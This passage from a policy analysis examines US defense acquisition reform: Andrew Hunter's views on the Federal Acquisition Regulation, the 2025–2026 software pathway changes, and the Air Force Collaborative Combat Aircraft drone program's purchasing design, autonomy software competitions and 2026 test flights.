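Some reformers wanted to go much further than Hunter and abolish the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general rulebook for contracts, or exempt the Pentagon from it. Hunter opposed them in a December 2018 CSIS commentary, *Bad Idea*. The FAR sets out how officials should research a market, run a competition and negotiate, and it provides standard clauses tested in millions of contracts. Without it, he argued, contracting offices would stall while they came up with substitutes.

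He added that critics often blame the FAR for rules that originate elsewhere. A separate Pentagon instruction creates the many layers of approval for a weapon, and many unpopular FAR clauses only carry out laws that Congress passed. Urgent wartime purchases had moved quickly with the FAR in force because they had flexible funding, strong leadership and fairly mature technology. He also worried about overusing other transactions, the agreements outside the FAR that the start-up in the radar example might use. If the Pentagon used them for every routine purchase, they would gradually accumulate the same requirements and lose the flexibility that made them useful.

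The case for far fewer rules starts with commercial companies' share of American research and development, which was 78% in 2022, compared with 6.6% for the Defense Department, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). The magazine also reports that the complexity of the acquisition process makes leading technology companies reluctant to sell to the Pentagon. Federal News Network's *Scraping off the barnacles of the defense acquisition system* proposes letting most provisions of acquisition law lapse unless Congress renews them, with a review at least every five years. It argues that some of them exist only to favor one part of the industry.

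Hunter's argument is a good one against abolition, but it barely applies to this proposal, because Congress could renew the useful clauses and drop the rest. He had asked for fewer clauses required by law and better rules for commercial technology. Jerry McGinn took a position close to Hunter's in George Mason University's *You don’t need to rewrite acquisition regulations to improve DoD buying* (2022), which prioritizes a change of mindset over new regulations.

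Officials' mindset is hard to change while they expect to be punished for failure. On the 2019 podcast, Hunter recalled that the Pentagon's research chief had canceled a missile-defense program that was not working, which looked like a healthy willingness to "fail fast." Congress then began investigating who was to blame. Hunter concluded that "government isn't wired that way," although his study lists the ability to fail fast among the benefits of adaptable systems.

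### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's executive order of April 2025 sought to limit the FAR to provisions that are essential or required by statute. The first revisions, in May, would shrink it significantly and let contracting officers use their "business judgment," in the words of a trade editor quoted in George Mason University's *Trump administration releases first wave acquisition regulation changes* (2025). This is a bigger cut than Hunter had asked for, but it avoids the abolition he feared. Whether officials use their new freedom will depend partly on how Congress treats the first ones who make bad decisions.

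The software reforms are closer to Hunter's plan. The Pentagon created its Software Acquisition Pathway in 2020 as a recommended approach, according to Federal Times' *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo*. In March 2025 Hegseth made it the preferred route for software in business systems and weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Hegseth signs memo pushing forward Software Acquisition Pathway expansion* (2025), an official described the aim as "cutting out middlemen" and buying software from software companies.

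*Leveraging Modern Systems Engineering Principles* (Hettema and Alexander, 2026) describes the pathway's two phases. In the planning phase, users and managers write a short statement of needs and plan the testing, contracts and design. In the execution phase, developers build a first version, try it with users and keep revising it. Developers should show software that works in operations within a year of the first funding, and deliver updates at least once a year after that.

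A December 2024 law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways*, comes closest to the lane Hunter wanted. It requires a pathway for software embedded in weapons and exempts it from the usual joint requirements process. The pathway also covers the surrounding hardware, but only if it is a commercial product or needs no new development. An existing jamming pod could probably qualify, but if a pod needed a newly designed antenna, the antenna would have to go through another route. Hunter's lane would have covered both pods. The law also requires updates only once a year, far slower than his "weeks and months," although programs can go faster. The Defense Innovation Board had also proposed software pathways in 2019, so the resemblance does not prove that Congress was following Hunter.

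The way software is funded has changed least. The pathway shortens approvals, but a program on it may still have to divide its work among the old budget accounts. A pilot lets some software programs use a single type of funding, or "color of money." The Consulting Report's undated *DoD Establishes Software Expert Team to Boost Acquisition Pathway Adoption* mentions calls to extend the pilot to all software programs, and reports only 50 programs on the pathway. The new portfolio executives may help, and the 2019 study favored managing by portfolio.

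There is little evidence of results. GAO found that the military's written policies for the software pathway fully adopted iterative development, while those for the three other weapon pathways did not. This doesn't show how soon users receive working software. Neither do many of the measures that Hettema and Alexander recommend, such as the share of staff who have had training and the share of interfaces that follow open standards, which programs would often report by self-assessment.

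GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon struggled to fully carry out its existing reforms across its weapons programs. Some programs delivered late because they entered a rapid pathway with immature technology. In 2018, Hunter had similarly credited the speed of wartime buying partly to mature technology. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* adds that GAO expects the average delivery time for major programs, already 12 years, to rise. Most of those programs build aircraft, ships and missiles, so the average shows how slowly the hardware that carries much of the Pentagon's AI is likely to arrive, but not whether the software pathway is working.

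## What did Hunter do about AI when he ran Air Force acquisition?

Hunter's best chance to put these ideas into practice was the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, under which the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The jets need AI, new hardware and frequent software changes, so the program faces most of the problems he had written about at CSIS. He considers it one of his signature achievements, according to his January 2025 exit interview with Breaking Defense.

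### What the aircraft do and what people decide

The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much to buy and fly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, wanted drones that cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. The service also expects to lose far more aircraft in a future war than it has in recent decades, and a general at Air Combat Command told a 2023 conference that losing drones would be easier to bear than losing an F-35 with a pilot aboard, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The magazine reported in March 2023 that the drones' planned missions were, in order of priority, shooting, electronic warfare and carrying sensors. The first version, Increment 1, is meant for fighting other aircraft.

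Each drone has two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps it in the air and takes it where it needs to go, while mission autonomy determines how it carries out its task. The pilot of a nearby fighter states a goal, such as having two drones block a group of approaching aircraft, rather than steering them. Mission autonomy might then choose their routes, decide which drone tracks which target, and recommend a shot.

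A person still has to confirm that the target is hostile and authorize the weapon. Aerospace America (2026) reported that Lieutenant Colonel Borger of Air Combat Command described this division of tasks at a 2026 panel and cited a Pentagon directive as the reason for it. Test crews at Eglin Air Force Base require their AI agents to get permission even before simulated shots.

### How the purchasing design works

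Hunter explained the method to Senate appropriators on May 15, 2024. Hunter (2024) wrote in *United States Air Force Acquisition* that the Air Force had often taken a "winner-take-all" approach, in which one prime contractor (the company with the main contract for an aircraft) controlled the aircraft's development and upkeep for decades. This left the Air Force with fewer suppliers and less room to negotiate, and made it harder to get technical data and add new technology. Such dependence on one supplier is usually called vendor lock. He called CCA a "Pathfinder" for a different approach.

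The Air Force buys the aircraft and the mission autonomy software in separate competitions, so if the software flies intercepts badly, it can change the software and keep the aircraft. If one company sold both as a single product, the Air Force could only press that company for a fix or replace the aircraft too.

For that to work, another company's software has to run on the same jet. The Air Force therefore owns government reference architectures, which are sets of interfaces that let parts from different suppliers work together. CCA uses two. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) connects mission autonomy to the aircraft, and the other covers mission systems, such as radars and radios. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)* compares the result of the second to an app store. To simplify, the autonomy software might send the aircraft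 a route and receive its position, speed and remaining fuel. Each company can keep its code secret as long as its software sends and accepts the agreed messages.

The protection against vendor lock-in is only as good as the interface. If a new tactic needs information that the standard messages do not carry, officials must either revise the standard or accept a private connection that one company controls, which brings the lock-in back. Someone in the government has to be able to tell these two options apart, which helps show why Hunter's statement to the Senate made government expertise the foundation of the whole approach.

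Companies that lose one round can also compete in the next, so the Air Force keeps several bidders and the winners have a reason to improve. Hunter told a CSIS audience in late 2024 that CCA was not a "win or lose for 30 years" contest, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA Increment 2 Requirements Left for New Air Force Leadership to Choose*. He said the losing companies had moved much of their work and many of their design teams straight to Increment 2.

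The Air Force also gives early aircraft to an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which works out tactics before ordinary squadrons receive the jets. Hunter said it was important for the unit to have real aircraft (Losey, 2024, *Air Force buying more drone wingmen to develop operational tactics*). Developers can then use what the unit's pilots learn to change the software during development, much as Hunter's 2019 study of adaptable systems had recommended.

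### Going around the prime contractor

Hunter also wanted to deal directly with the companies that make mission systems. In September 2024 he said these systems have to work together across much of the force, so buying them only through the prime contractor on each aircraft made little sense (Defense One's *Mission systems sold separately* (2024)). Two months later he added that buying directly would make it easier for small suppliers to get started and let large contractors sell equipment for aircraft that their competitors build (Defense One's *How the Air Force is revamping acquisition to prepare for a Pacific* (2024)). In his exit interview he also gave a business reason, saying the government would see for itself where its money was going and how fast the technology was developing.

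A prime contractor that chooses its own suppliers is responsible for making the parts fit. The drawback of having the Air Force choose the parts is that if the radar and the autonomy software don't work together, each supplier can blame the other. Hunter still expected prime contractors to integrate the parts, even though they would not have picked them.

Integration seems to be the main difficulty. Major Trent McMullen, whose squadron at Eglin flies AI agents on older XQ-58 drones, told the 2026 panel that creating the agents had been easier than connecting them to old hardware and data links and working under requirements written without autonomy in mind. His account is some of the best support for Hunter's 2018 claim that AI depends on what surrounds the algorithm. It also means that buying the parts separately adds work where the program already seems to have the most difficulty.

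### The record up to January 2025

Early in his tenure, before the Air Force had a strategy for CCA, Hunter said he was inclined against choosing "one company that does everything" (DefenseScoop's *Air Force still fleshing out acquisition strategy for NGAD robotic wingmen*). He also said the Air Force had run many demonstrations but fielded little, and that he would concentrate money on fielding. On May 18, 2023, he said the competition had a "heavy focus" on nontraditional companies, which have done little business under standard defense contracts, though some of the large contractors would also compete (George Mason University (2023)).

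Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman won initial contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft in January 2024. In April the Air Force picked Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft and kept the others in a pool of more than 20 companies that could compete for later work, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*.

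Anduril is a venture-backed newcomer, but General Atomics has sold drones to the military for decades, so the "heavy focus" produced one nontraditional winner out of two. Blue Force Technologies, a small company in North Carolina, developed Anduril's jet, called Fury, before Anduril bought the company in September 2023. Because a much richer company took the design toward production, this is weak evidence that a small supplier can now cross the valley of death on its own.

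Skyborg, an autonomy software project at the Air Force Research Laboratory, had no program of record to move into. Hunter told the Senate that when the work showed promise, the Air Force essentially turned it into one, as the foundation for CCA.

Planned spending on CCA grew. In September 2023 the plan was to spend $5.8 billion in fiscal 2024 through 2028. The planned development figures in a Congressional Research Service table add up to about $8.9 billion for fiscal 2025 through 2029, but nearly 70% of that fell in the last two years, when Hunter and Kendall would be gone. For fiscal 2025 alone, the Air Force requested about $557 million, roughly a sixth of the $3.3 billion that Hunter, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Air Force, Force Structure and Modernization Programs*, sought for CCA and the next crewed fighter together.

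In November 2024 Hunter said he had approved buying more aircraft from both companies for the experimental unit. He did not say how many or when they would be delivered (Defense One's *Air Force ordering more robot wingmen for its experimentation unit*).

That purchase is the clearest case of a CCA decision that was Hunter's own. Other people made many of the important choices:

- Kendall made CCA a priority in early 2022, before there was a purchasing strategy. He set the price goal and the planning figure of 1,000 aircraft, or two for each of 500 advanced fighters.
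- Congress controlled the money, and late budgets cost the program time. In March 2024 Hunter told a House panel that stopgap funding had kept the Air Force from starting the experimental unit, Defense Daily reported. House appropriators then proposed trimming the 2025 request by about $26 million (Montalbano (2024), in *House appropriators want to slightly trim CCA dollars while touting program's success*), while their Senate counterparts wanted to double it with money from the crewed fighter.
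- Program staff worked out much of the method. Voorheis, Kuite and Helfrich, who ran the fighter office and its development work, gave their own briefing on a "Next Gen Acquisition Model." Their predecessor, Brigadier General Dale White, had expected in 2023 that one vendor would eventually integrate the aircraft, autonomy and mission systems. The program has since moved closer to Hunter's early inclination.

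Hunter's own contribution was to back this approach as acquisition chief, defend it before Congress, and try to extend it to other aircraft, including a planned tanker. When he left, the Air Force had not decided whether Increment 2 should be more sophisticated than the first version or cheaper, and it left the decision to the incoming Trump administration. Hunter said the lack of a 2025 budget had already stalled the work.

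In the exit interview, Hunter said the Defense Department was able to adopt "the new thing" and had done so with CCA. He could fairly claim that the Air Force had changed how it bought an aircraft, but it was early to declare success. Although both designs had passed a critical review, the companies did not expect to fly them until later in 2025.

He also said he had "1,000 regrets every single day" and wished he had made decisions faster. Whenever the Air Force did something good, he asked himself why he hadn't done it earlier. He didn't name a particular decision, but he may have been thinking of the aircraft for the experimental unit, since he announced them two months before leaving office. Congress caused some of that delay.

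### What happened in 2026

The Air Force announced in February 2026 that mission autonomy software from RTX Collins was flying on the General Atomics prototype and Shield AI's was flying on Anduril's, with both using the government's interface (U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). That month Anduril also tested switching mission software during a flight. Anduril's flight software flew the jet to the test area, Shield AI's Hivemind performed a series of tasks, and then Anduril's own mission software repeated them.

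This is good evidence that the interface works, and the Air Force had that evidence well before production. The harder test will come when the Air Force wants to switch from one company's software after years of added features, when pilots are used to it.

On June 17 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, four months early according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. All five original companies had been able to bid again. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who now heads the fighter portfolio, insisted that this was a completely new selection, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026). But only the two winners had received two years of government money to build and fly their designs. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* had predicted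 that the 2024 awards would probably settle the design of Increment 1, and they did. Helfrich does not intend to reopen Increment 1 to the losers, so only two suppliers will compete for shares of each order, compared with one supplier in a traditional fighter program.

The software competition is more open. Six companies hold six-year contracts, and the Air Force can buy licenses from any of them over that period. It is paying three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, to compete through the first of two six-month rounds, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A vendor receives its full license fee only if its software gives operators the combat capability they need.

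Much will depend on whether the five other companies keep their software compatible with a changing interface after 2027. A company without orders has to do this at its own expense and may stop. If all five did, the Air Force would have six companies under contract but only one usable product. Small regular orders to a second supplier would guard against this, at some cost.

Increment 2 has gone forward as a separate competition. Nine companies received early contracts, and up to six designs could advance after a concept phase that may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman*).

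### Cost, schedule and flights

The Air Force does not disclose the cost of the program or the size of the first three orders. Helfrich said the aircraft was meeting its target of about a third of the cost of an F-35, but outsiders cannot check the price without the order sizes. Breaking Defense used a recent F-35 price of $82.5 million and estimated less than $30 million per drone. At $27.5 million each, 150 aircraft would cost about $4.1 billion and 1,000 would cost $27.5 billion, excluding development, weapons and upkeep. For fiscal 2027, the service requested about $1.4 billion for development and nearly $1 billion for procurement.

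CCA has kept to its schedule better than most programs. Borger said it was going from design to first production in less than three years, compared with 15 to 20 years from design to first fielding for many traditional aircraft. That comparison somewhat overstates CCA's advantage, because first production comes before first fielding. Hunter told Congress in 2023 that the first aircraft would arrive in "the later 2020s," and the Air Force still expects them around the end of the decade. It wants more than 150 by then, at least 500 by 2032 and eventually about 1,000.

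A General Atomics prototype crashed in 2026, and a month-long grounding followed. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the choice of companies. Hunter had argued in 2024 that the Air Force should judge the airworthiness of cheap, uncrewed aircraft in a "fundamentally new way", which implies tolerating some crashes. One crash is too little evidence to judge whether the program has set that tolerance sensibly.

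The flights became more demanding in the second half of the year. In July, an Anduril prototype fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target while a human oversaw the release, according to Air Force Materiel Command. By September, the General Atomics jet was flying with crewed fighters, though real teaming trials had not yet begun (Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to Anduril's jet in flight (Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). These are real advances, but single demonstrations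 do not show how often the software fails.

### Independent criticism

In its July 2026 review of the Pentagon's costliest weapons, GAO warned about rapid programs that start with immature technology, as 18 of 40 did between 2018 and 2025. It recommended that such programs begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The review did not assess CCA individually, but the warning is relevant to that program.

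CCA's managers have deliberately accepted a related risk. In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 presentation from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, they called the schedule "sacred" and said they expected concurrency, which means producing a system while still developing and testing it. If a late test exposes a flaw in the airframe, the Air Force will have to repair jets it has already bought. Faults in the mission software are easier to correct after delivery, partly because the software is separate from the aircraft. In 2024, Helfrich responded to worries about schedule and cost by saying that the program stops adding features once the design is "good enough." CCA also started with existing prototypes and years of laboratory work on autonomy, so it had less left to develop than many rapid programs.

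In *Ready Player None?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, Sharp used interviews, a survey and a historical case to examine the whole process from design to combat. He found significant progress in defining the problem and obtaining money, but less in developing, deploying and using the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service also asked whether the Air Force had planned adequately for testing, storing and transporting hundreds of large drones. The 2026 flights partly address the criticism about development. On deployment, Anduril's chief engineer for Fury said that in an early trial with the experimental unit, maintainers and operators learned their jobs within a week and one maintainer could prepare the jet for its next flight. He is not an independent source, though, and keeping one jet flying is far easier than supplying a hundred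 across the Pacific.

How to use the aircraft in combat remains the least settled part. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in Hunter's old office, warned on December 1, 2026, that the Air Force could end up "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. A pilot who has to fly a fighter, watch eight drones and approve their shots may have only seconds to examine each target, and could end up approving whatever the software recommends. Cropsey wants crews to make their mistakes in simulation first, and he wants the choices presented to pilots to be as simple as using a phone.
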